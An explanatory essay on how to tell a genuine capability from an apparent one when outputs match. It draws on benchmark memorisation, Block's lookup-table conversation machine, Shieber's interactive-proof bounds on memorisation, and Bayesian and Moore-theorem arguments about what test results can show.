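# Telling a real capability from the illusion of one when behaviour looks the same

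## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

A system can give correct answers without having the ability that its answers suggest. Philosophers of mind and psychologists have long asked how to recognise such cases. The question is now a practical one in artificial intelligence, where people must decide whether a program that solves problems is reasoning, or whether one that describes its own states has any access to them. The evidence is usually behaviour, which may be the same either way. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that the only way to settle the matter is to study how the system produces its answers. Others think that well-chosen tests are enough, or that nothing remains to settle once the answers are reliably right.

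Two simple programs illustrate the problem. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 99, both print the sum. The first adds column by column, as schoolchildren do on paper. For 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, adds that 1 to 4 and 3, and prints 85. The second looks up the pair in a table of 10,000 sums, one for each possible pair, and also prints 85. The programs agree on every pair in the table but differ on 100 + 1. The first handles the third column like the other two and prints 101, while the second finds no entry and stops with an error.

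*Performance* is what a system does on a given occasion or test. If an examiner draws 500 pairs at random from the table, both programs score 500 out of 500. A *capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. The conditions matter because both programs can produce the right sum for numbers below 100, but only the carrying program can beyond that. Linguists and psychologists draw a similar distinction between performance and "competence", which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) apply to AI in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. A single test result does not prove that an ability is present or absent. A child, for example, may fail a test because she misunderstands the wording of the question.

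A system's *mechanism* is the set of parts and steps that turn its inputs into its outputs. One program uses columns and a carry, and the other uses a table and a search. A *performance claim* is a claim that a system reliably produces the right outputs over a stated range of inputs. "It gives the right sum for every pair from 0 to 99" is a performance claim, and it is true of both programs. A *process claim* is a claim that the outputs come from a certain kind of process. An example is "It works the sum out from the digits", which is true only of the program that uses columns and a carry. Everyday words such as "adds", "reasons" and "understands" can be used to make either kind of claim, and this ambiguity causes much of the confusion.

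### Three illusions

Someone who watched the table program and concluded that it could add might be wrong about the range of the ability, whose ability it was, or the process behind it. All three mistakes are possible here because the program fails at 100 + 1, whoever filled in the table did the arithmetic, and the program looks sums up instead of working them out. In real cases, someone can make one of these mistakes without making the others.

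Benchmarks are the standard sets of problems on which developers compare AI models, and the usual worry about them is range. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks from public Python projects. A model reads a description of a fault and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that every leading model it tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, the original human fix or exact details of the task text. Given a snippet of one description, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 supplied the right class and method and the new condition that the fix had introduced. The models had evidently seen some of the solutions in training. Scores had reached 80.9%, but they were a poor guide to how the models would do on unpublished code. OpenAI gave no figure for how many of the passes came from memory.

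Sometimes an ability credited to software belongs to people the user cannot see. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, April 2025) announced charges against the founder of Nate, an app that supposedly used AI to buy goods from any shopping website. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand. The founder pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). If the allegations are true, customers could not have learned whether the software worked just by checking that their orders arrived.

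The hidden helper can also be someone who wrote a text that the model found. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found references to existing solutions. The model was able to search the literature, but the people who wrote the papers had solved the problems.

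That Christmas, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted an AI proof of Erdős problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). The model may have borrowed from the earlier solution, but the existence of that solution doesn't show that it did, since the same proof can be found twice independently. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dated from 1946. Even when there is no earlier proof, an expert prompting the model can supply the hard part with a hint. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reported that models often pieced known theorems together in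 dialogue with mathematicians.

An observer can also be right about the range and the owner and still name the wrong process. If the table covered every pair that anyone will ever type, no user would ever see a wrong sum, but the program would still work nothing out when a question arrived. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) defines mimicry along these lines, as reproducing the outward signs of a capacity without the mechanism that people ordinarily take the capacity to require. The same paper warns that calling a system's behaviour mimicry at the outset assumes much of what is in dispute. Applying the definition also requires some agreement about which mechanism a capacity needs, and there is much less agreement about reasoning than there is about column addition.

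Testing a system on a wider range of tasks can show that its ability is narrow, and tracing who did the work can reveal a hidden helper. These checks may not reveal a wrong account of the process behind the behaviour, so the argument for looking inside the system is strongest in that case.

### Watching, experimenting and looking inside

Watching a system means recording what it does with whatever inputs come along. A shopkeeper who used the table program for years on prices below 100 would learn only that it was reliable. Experimenting on a system's inputs means choosing them because rival hypotheses predict different outputs. Typing 100 + 1 is one such experiment. Timing the answers may be another, if carrying takes longer when there are more digits.

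Inspection means reading the steps inside the program, or altering one to see what else changes. Changing the table's entry for 47 and 38 makes exactly one sum go wrong. In the other program, deleting the carry from the units to the tens makes 4,500 of the 10,000 sums go wrong, all those whose last digits add up to 10 or more. Even someone who cannot read code can infer the mechanism from which sums fail. Van Duijn and colleagues class both watching and experimenting as behavioural evidence, since both treat the system as a closed box. They distinguish this from evidence of what information a system encodes and evidence of whether it uses that information.

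Looking inside a language model is harder than looking inside a program that somebody wrote. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called *weights*. Given some text, it computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train the network on enormous quantities of text, gradually adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. They usually then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, using example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable results. While processing an input, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers called *activations*, which change from one question to the next while the weights stay fixed. Anyone with full access can print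 out both, but no programmer chose the steps and the numbers are unlabelled, so researchers need special methods to interpret them.

The training also affects what a model's behaviour can show. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, contrasts language models with animals. A language model learned to produce signs of pain by imitating creatures that feel pain, whereas nobody supposes that an animal acquired its signs this way. Imitation is therefore a rival explanation for a model's human-sounding behaviour, but not for the animal's behaviour.

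Public argument over whether models "really" reason has swung back and forth. In one case described by Quanta Magazine, researchers at Apple reported that models which write out their reasoning suffered "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions, and then models of the same kind won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. More results will not settle the argument if the two sides disagree about what a result can show.

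### The argument for inspection

The case for looking inside has four premises.

1. The claim at issue concerns how the outputs arise, not only that they arise.
2. The observations to hand are about equally likely whether the capability is real or only apparent.
3. No further test of behaviour would separate the two possibilities.
4. Inspecting the mechanism would separate them.

So anyone who wants to settle the claim must inspect the mechanism.

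The adding programs illustrate the argument. If the claim is only that a program gives the right sums below 100, premise 1 is false and there is no reason to look inside. If the claim is that the program calculates the sums, premises 1 and 2 both hold after 500 correct answers from within the table. Premise 3 still fails, because the examiner can type 100 + 1. To make it true, somebody would have to restrict the examiner, say with a keypad that accepts only two digits per number and a fixed delay before every answer. Premise 3 is about every test that anyone could run, so a series of uninformative tests does not establish it.

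The conclusion is also slightly too strong, because there is evidence besides behaviour and mechanism. The author of the table program could explain how it works, and a developer can search a model's training text for the answers to a test. The "must" in the conclusion holds only where such evidence is missing or inconclusive.

### Konigsberg's version

Konigsberg's *Beyond Behavior* (2026) makes the argument at full length and traces the problem to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether an interrogator can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. Konigsberg reads this as a decision, inherited by today's benchmarks, to count only behaviour as evidence of intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) gives a different history, in which the founders of AI took Turing's proposal as a definition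 of their problem and never thought of running it as a practical test. Konigsberg classes the statement that GPT-4 scores 86% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, as a performance claim, and the statement that GPT-4 understands language as a "construct claim", which needs evidence about process as well as behaviour.

The argument centres on an output *o* and the set *M(o)* of mechanisms that could have produced it. A test shows *o* but not which mechanism produced it. This matters because the mechanisms do not all deserve the same description. Some break a problem into parts and apply principles to each, some match it to a remembered example, and some exploit an accident of wording. Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks cannot help, because any benchmark records only inputs and outputs.

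The notation makes that conclusion look stronger than it is, because it deals with one output at a time. A test has many questions, and the true mechanism must be able to answer all of them as the system did, so each new question can rule out candidates. The table of 10,000 sums can answer 10,000 questions, but the next one rules it out. Some larger table will always fit the answers, up to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by lookup. Whether a *plausible* rival remains depends on the system and the test. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) offers a framework for checking this, in which researchers build a system without the cognitive competence in question and see whether it reaches the same outputs or the same score. If it does, the score alone is not enough to show that the original system has the competence.

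Konigsberg's main support comes from the history of psychology. From John Watson's manifesto of 1913 until the late 1950s, behaviourists restricted the subject to observable behaviour and left out internal rules and representations. That left them unable to explain some of what they observed. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature, a "wug", and then a picture of two. The children said "wugs", a word they had never heard, and the obvious explanation is that they were applying an internal rule for forming plurals. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler timed people as they judged whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Response times rose linearly with the angle between the drawings, by about a second for every 60 degrees, as though people were turning the object in their minds. Konigsberg wants AI research to follow psychology's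 example by keeping behaviour as evidence but no longer treating it as sufficient.

This history supports premise 1 much better than premise 3. It shows that questions about process can be good scientific questions, but Berko, Shepard and Metzler did not examine brains. They inferred the mechanism from answers and timings, by choosing their inputs well. Konigsberg counts such experiments as evidence about process, along with a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues. They added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. That study also worked by changing an input and scoring an output. *Beyond Behavior* therefore makes a good case against relying on ordinary benchmark scores, but a weaker one that researchers must look inside. Konigsberg wants them to look inside, and notes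 that networks are easier to examine than brains. Konigsberg also concedes that the parallel is imperfect, because nobody doubted that people have internal processes of the relevant kind, whereas it is an open question whether anything in a neural network should be called reasoning.

Premise 2 has to be judged case by case. Under the standard in *Just aware enough* (2026), evaluators should credit a system with an ability only if it succeeds reliably and they have grounds to rule out memorisation and gaming. Where both conditions are met, the observations no longer fit the two hypotheses equally well. Premise 4 faces a practical objection, which Konigsberg grants, that the methods for reading networks are immature. It also faces an objection of principle, because seeing the steps does not settle which steps count as exercising the ability. For example, the carrying program may well look up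 7 + 8 in a small table of one-digit sums, and most people would still say that it adds.

Premises 3 and 1 are the most disputed, premise 3 for the reasons that Konigsberg's own examples bring out. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information, and holds that it can be purely behavioural. On this view, a model that reaches a new result by imitating the steps of human reasoning is reasoning. If that is right, "it reasons" is a performance claim after all, and nothing found inside the model could overturn it.

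A related objection is that users need to know only that a system works. Konigsberg replies that users also care about cases nobody has tested. A diagnostic tool that works through what symptoms mean together can handle a combination missing from the medical literature, while one that matches patients to earlier patients may miss the diagnosis. This is a good reason to care about mechanisms, but someone who thinks only performance matters can accept it too. On that view, a tool that fails on unfamiliar combinations of symptoms performs well on a narrower range of cases than its users thought.

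## Is a capability anything more than reliable performance?

Someone who thinks that only performance matters will reject the first premise of the argument for inspection. On this view, "can add" means reliably giving the right sums over some range of numbers, however the system produces them. A claim about a capability is therefore never a claim about how the outputs arise. The view has a long history in philosophy, and some AI researchers still define capabilities this way.

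### Abilities as dispositions

A glass is brittle if it would break when struck. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that mental abilities are dispositions of this kind. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against this view, quotes Ryle's remark that to have a dispositional property "is not to be in a particular state". For Ryle, calling a glass brittle means only that it breaks easily, and does not identify a cause of the breaking. Likewise, he thought that people who judge a performance intelligent are asking what the performer is able and inclined to do, not looking for the hidden causes of the performance.

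A year later Turing gave the idea a practical form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, his test replaced a question he thought "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. He modelled it on a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in other rooms and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing described a simpler version, where a jury questions a machine that pretends to be a man. Sometimes the jury is questioning an actual man, so it would be wrong some of the time if it always answered "machine". Turing regarded success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since a machine might think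 quite differently from a person and do badly.

Luck is a difficulty for any view of this kind. A program that typed random characters would have some minute chance of passing a Turing test, but nobody would say it could hold a conversation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how language models acquire reasoning skills in training, deals with luck by setting a threshold. A model counts as capable of solving a problem if its probability of doing so, within a fixed computing budget, is at least some chosen value. Meeting the threshold does not ensure, as the paper claims it does, that the model has the "intrinsic features" that the problem requires. The table program from the previous section gives the sum of 47 and 38 with probability 1, but its only relevant feature is an entry for that pair.

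The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have a more careful version, based on how people talk about each other's abilities. A pianist waiting for a bus can play the piano, because she would play if she sat down at one and tried. On their analysis, a model can do a task if there are conditions, such as a suitable wording of the prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model counts as trying to add, whether or not it has intentions, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. An examiner can test this by changing something that matters to the task, which should change the output, and then something that doesn't, which should not. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would also say 57 to 24 + 34, so it was not trying to add.

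This analysis can identify many fakes from behaviour alone, but under it a complete lookup table counts as having the capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man named Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin has merely memorised the vases in the test, his score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. If he has memorised every Ming vase in existence, they think it fair to say that he can. By the same reasoning, the table program can add numbers below 100, because its output changes with the digits and it has an answer for every pair. Harding and Sharadin also accept that a purely behavioural test cannot separate two abilities that never differ in behaviour, and that finding the best explanation of an output may then require looking inside the model.

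### Block's conversation machine

Block argues that a system could behave intelligently in every situation and still have no intelligence. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. He first revises the view he wants to refute so that it avoids an easy objection.

Block first removes human judges, because they are unreliable. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Other judges might reject an intelligent machine merely because its style was odd. Block therefore grants that someone can say in purely behavioural terms what makes a reply "sensible". He also replaces dispositions with capacities, because a paralysed person is not disposed to reply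 to anything and a clever person may play dumb, but both have the capacity to reply sensibly.

The repaired definition is that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, so a system can't qualify just because its questioners lack imagination. This definition escapes the usual objections to behaviourism. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and it is just as easy to imagine actors who show pain perfectly but feel none. A perfect pretender to intelligence is much harder to imagine, since keeping up the pretence seems to take intelligence, but Block describes a machine that would do it without being intelligent.

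Two people at keyboards can type only so much in an hour, so the number of different conversations they could produce is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large, clever and very well-funded team that lists every conversation in which the second party's replies are all sensible, using its own judgement about what counts as sensible. To keep the replies in character, the team might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say if a nephew had her answer silly questions at a teletype.

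The machine stores this list and follows one simple procedure:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. In another version, the team arranges the material as a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point.

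A lookup table can reproduce the timing of a person's answers as well as their content. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and that a judge would notice if the machine imitating her did not. He proposes storing, with each reply, the time at which each character should appear. Timing the answers would not expose such a table, though it might expose one without these timings.

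The machine has the capacity that the definition requires, for any conversation of up to an hour. According to Block, it nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun and put it on the list. A capacity for sensible behaviour is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Block calls this doctrine *psychologism*. He thinks it applies to action as well as talk, because an intelligent being's senses could be limited to a finite number of possible patterns, like a digital camera's. A team could then, in principle, list a response to every sequence of those patterns.

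One objection is that this argument would rule out intelligence in any computer, because programmers are behind everything a computer does. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce remarks that none of its makers had thought of. Its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own however much her parents did to develop it.

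### Grandmasters and Martians

People usually judge intelligence by what someone says and does, but Block argues that the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances, so his condition about what goes on inside doesn't give the word a new meaning. He illustrates this with a chess story, which the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. Jones, an amateur, plays two grandmasters at once, taking black in one game and white in the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and continues this way to the end. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is bound to score one point out of two, a superb result for an amateur. Anyone who had called Jones a genius would withdraw the compliment on learning his method, and would not be using the word in a new sense.

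The chess story supports Block's conclusion less directly than it seems to. Jones needs live help, so this is the illusion of the hidden helper, like the call centre that prosecutors say was behind the shopping app. If one grandmaster goes home, Jones has no idea what to play, and an examiner could discover this without asking how Jones thinks. The conversation machine gets no help while it runs. Block adds in a note that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no team behind it, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary kind. His case therefore rests on the simplicity of the machine's processing. The chess story doesn't show that such simple processing rules out intelligence, because it is about borrowed moves.

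A different worry is that psychologism makes human psychology the standard for everyone. Block imagines that people meet Martians who talk, trade and make films as humans do, and that psychologists then find that Martian minds work quite differently. He compares the difference to a choice between engineering designs. To build a machine that draws inferences from English sentences, one engineer might have it apply rules directly to the English, while another might have it first translate each sentence into logical notation. Both designs could work. Denying that the Martians are intelligent because their minds have a different design from ours would be, in Block's phrase, "crude human chauvinism".

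Psychologism is compatible with this verdict because it requires only that intelligent behaviour not come from at least one kind of process, the kind in the conversation machine. It leaves open how many other kinds would do. Block says that the machine lacks "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He wishes he could say more, but does not think he has to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, a critic could reject it without having a better one.

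### Is the fault in the behaviour after all?

Hanoch Ben-Yami draws the opposite conclusion, that the same machine supports a form of behaviourism. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he agrees that it lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He appeals to Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

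A reply of this kind works only if the machine's behaviour differs in some way from a person's. The machine's replies can't cover current events, because the team finished the list before the conversation began, but Block points out that ignorance of the news is not stupidity, and that the team could imitate a castaway who has heard none for twenty-five years. McDermott observes that the trick also depends on judges not comparing notes, because the same table governs every conversation and the repetition could give it away. A more serious difference is that the machine cannot go on talking after the hour is up, as a person can.

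Block replies that people have limits too. No human could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years, and a team could in principle write a table long enough for a human lifetime. A critic may answer that this human limit is an accident of biology, since a person with unlimited memory and no risk of death could converse forever, while any particular table would still run out. Block readily agrees, because the critic can make this point only by talking about mechanisms. The critic has to distinguish a person's memory from the processes that use it, and ask what those processes would do with more memory.

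The adding programs illustrate Block's point. With more blank memory, the carrying program can add longer numbers. The table program will still stop at 100 + 1, however much blank memory it has, until somebody fills in the new entries. This difference appears in behaviour, but to set up the comparison, an examiner has to know which part of each program is memory and which part does the processing.

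McDermott raises a different objection, about where the table came from. Because Block has a team of writers compose the replies, it is natural to credit them with all the intelligence. But suppose that cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, and a second program converts it, step by step, into a table that gives the same replies for an hour. This would be an extreme case of storing results in advance, which programmers often do to speed up software. No writer would have thought of any of the replies. McDermott concludes that the table would be as intelligent as the original program, though it would work for only an hour, and that people should attribute to it whatever mental states they would attribute to the program.

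This makes Block's verdict on the machine less secure, and intuitions about a toaster seem unlikely to settle the matter. But it does not show that capability claims are never about process. If the carrying program filled in the table of 10,000 sums overnight, the entries would come from genuine arithmetic. The table program would still not be working out 47 + 38 when a customer asks, because the carrying program had already done so. McDermott addresses whether such a table deserves the word "intelligent". He gives no reason to think that looking up a reply and working it out are the same process.

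Shieber describes the underlying disagreement with two comparisons. Some people think of intelligence as being like a cold. Peter may cough and stay in bed without being ill, because illness needs a germ as well as symptoms. Others think of it as being like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it is silly to say that he is only faking fluency. The first premise therefore has to be judged claim by claim. If saying that a system can hold an hour's conversation means only that it is fluent, the claim is true of Block's machine. But it is false that the machine thinks up its replies as it goes along, because that is a claim about the process that produces them.

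### The size of the table

Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block raises this objection himself, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, vastly more than the number of particles in the universe. The branching tree saves space because it stores only one reply to each remark, but if the interrogator types fifty of the hundred sentences, it still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

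Block replies that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. This is a fair reply to a definition. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, answer that Turing never offered one. He needed only the claim that any machine that does well in his game in the actual world is thinking, and a machine that could not exist in the actual world is not a counterexample to that claim.

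Other critics add a condition to rule the table out. Block notes that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, had described the job of intelligence as keeping searches from exploding exponentially. A search explodes exponentially if each further step multiplies the work, say by ten, so that three steps take a thousand times as much. At a conference in 1978, Daniel Dennett argued that intelligence should mean responding sensibly in a way that avoids this. David Dowe and Alan Hájek later similarly proposed that a program should pass the test and also be of reasonable size, which would show that it had compressed what it knows about the world.

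Block's main answer to Dennett is that the amendment supports Block's own view, psychologism, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its replies. He adds that "avoids" is ambiguous. Perhaps human brains also use methods that would run into a combinatorial explosion on long enough tasks, and these methods work because ordinary tasks are short. If so, a strict condition would exclude people, while a lax one might admit a more compact version of the table.

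Block also doubts that the amendment would exclude every impostor. He imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in her body. This need not cause an explosion, because the computer solves the same equations over and over. Yet Block thinks it would be calculating trajectories, not doing philosophy, even if its output were philosophy. He was inclined to think the same about a robot that worked out its replies from a complete theory of someone's psychology, though according to Shieber, he later said that this suggestion went too far. The intuition is much weaker in these examples than in the case of the table, because a detailed model of a person's psychology doesn't seem obviously unintelligent in the way a list of canned replies does.

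### How short a conversation excludes a table

Shieber concedes Block's point that passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee anything about the process behind it. But he thinks examiners can use a system's behaviour to test whether it has memorised its replies, if they accept a tiny chance of error and a very weak assumption about physics.

His model is the *interactive proof*, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter claims to know that two large networks of dots and lines differ in structure, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. Victoria cannot check this herself, so she secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its dots and asks Peter which one she started from. If the networks differ, Peter can find the answer every time. If they have the same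 structure, he can only guess, because the shuffled copy could have come from either one. He would then guess correctly twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

A Turing test can establish a general capacity in a similar way. Shieber supposes, for the sake of argument, that a system has such a capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks, including those nobody ever tries. If a judge draws *k* sequences at random, the probability that a system below that threshold would do well on more than three-quarters of them by luck is less than *e* to the power −*k*/16. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

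Memorisation is still possible, because Block's machine has the general capacity too. A table needs only 1,000 entries to handle the 1,000 sequences the judge happened to draw, but the number it needs to handle half of those the judge might have drawn grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, so each additional character roughly doubles the number of likely texts.

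Shieber then works out how many entries there could be:

- The smallest region that could store a bit is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. Any attempt to use a smaller one would need so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. This gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre.
- The part of the universe that could affect any given place is no wider than the distance that light has travelled since the Big Bang, about 15 billion light years on his figures. Its volume is less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres.
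- Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he raises to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.

Doubling something about 670 times multiplies it by slightly more than 10²⁰⁰, so a table that filled the universe would run out of entries after about 670 characters, or 140 words. At 200 words a minute, saying those words takes less than a minute. Only the judge's words multiply the entries, because the table needs just one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the machine talks as much as the judge, the table runs out after nearly a minute and a half of conversation.

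The result hardly depends on the physics. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would last for only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of talk. Leaving gaps in the table does not help much either, because omitting half the entries saves only as much space as shortening the conversation by one character. If the judge goes 100 characters past the limit, the largest table the universe could hold would cover about one in 10³⁰ of the likely conversations.

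Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduced the limit further. Updated figures for the universe gave 36.6 seconds. But a machine of that size would be useless in conversation, since a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. If the machine has to reach its memory before the test is over, the limit falls to about 27 seconds, and the age of the universe no longer matters. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

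The same arithmetic applies to language models. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. On Shieber's assumptions about English, it has no room to store a separate reply to every likely remark longer than about 44 characters, or roughly nine words. If such a network responds sensibly to long and freely chosen questions, it is not looking up its replies in a list of whole conversations. The calculation doesn't rule out memorised answers on a fixed benchmark, because the answers to 500 published questions would fit into a tiny fraction of the network.

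The judge's freedom also matters because, as Shieber notes, a transcript convinces only the person who asked the questions. A developer could steer the conversation towards topics that the program handles well, and the transcript would look the same. Shieber also gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters' moves. The program needs almost no storage, so no limit on size would exclude it. An examiner has to cut its connection to the outside to catch it.

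Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's objection, not to have shown that anything that passes the test is intelligent. A lookup table could have produced any finite run of behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't prove which process produced it. In 1956 Edward Moore proved a related theorem about finite experiments on machines. But if the behaviour is varied enough and storage has a known limit, we can rule out a table of whole conversations. This doesn't rule out processes small enough to fit within that limit, including those that join stored fragments with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and people can still disagree about which of these processes deserve to be called thinking.

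## Why correct behaviour can fail to count as evidence

No finite run of good answers proves which process produced it, but evidence can be useful without being proof, as when muddy footprints under a window make a burglary more likely. The second premise of the argument for inspection makes the stronger claim that the available observations are about equally likely whether the capability is real or only apparent. If so, they should hardly change anyone's mind, however impressive they look.

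### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

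Passing a test is weak evidence of an ability if a system without the ability would probably pass too. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's ability is real. The model passes a test that it would pass with probability 0.95 if the ability were real and 0.90 if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the pass raises the examiner's probability only to about 21%. If a system without the ability would have passed with probability 0.05 instead, the same pass would raise it to about 83%. The score alone does not show how likely a system without the ability was to pass.

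| Chance of passing with the ability | Chance of passing without it | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 83% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Weak evidence can add up if each test gives a system without the ability a fresh chance to fail. Fifty passes with a ratio of 1.06 would then multiply the odds by about 15 and raise the examiner's probability from 20% to 79%. But tests often don't provide that fresh chance. Suppose the 0.90 is the chance that someone leaked the whole exam. A single leak would then account for all fifty passes, and the last forty-nine would add no evidence that the ability is real. If the ratio is exactly 1, the probability stays at 20% however many tests the system passes.

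### Moore's theorem

Moore's theorem of 1956 guarantees that some rival with a ratio of 1 always exists. For any finite experiment on a machine, a different machine would have given the same results, and some further experiment would tell the two apart. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) describes a machine in Moore's sense as a finite set of internal states with a fixed rule for moving between them. A state is whatever the machine retains from its past that can affect what it does next.

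Suppose a sealed box has one button and a lamp that shows green or red at each press, and the lamp has shown green a thousand times in a row. The box may always show green, or it may count the presses and show red on the next one. The same argument applies to any machine, because a rule inferred from finitely many observations may be the whole rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. The next output of any sealed box can therefore be, as *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) puts it, "a complete surprise".

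This is as true of clocks and people as it is of AI, and *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* adds that it doesn't threaten the methods of any science. Bayes' rule shows why. The counting box and the plain box were equally likely to produce the thousand greens, so seeing them doesn't change the odds between the two. Moore proved that a rival like the counting box exists, but if nobody had any reason to suspect a hidden counter, that rival was very unlikely to begin with and remains so.

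If the examiner knows that the box has at most two states, three presses are enough to predict everything it will ever do, whereas without that limit a thousand were not enough. Suppose the first two presses give green and green. The lamp will then always be green, because the box either stayed in its first state, where it will remain, or moved to a second state that also shows green, and it has no third. If the first two presses give green and then red, the examiner needs a third. Another red means that the box is stuck in its second state and will always show red, while a green means that it has gone back to the first and will keep alternating.

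According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, if a machine has *r* states that all behave differently, a sequence of *r* − 1 inputs is enough to tell any two of those states apart, so a two-state machine needs only one input. No algorithm can identify every machine whose number of states is unknown, though many such machines can be identified.

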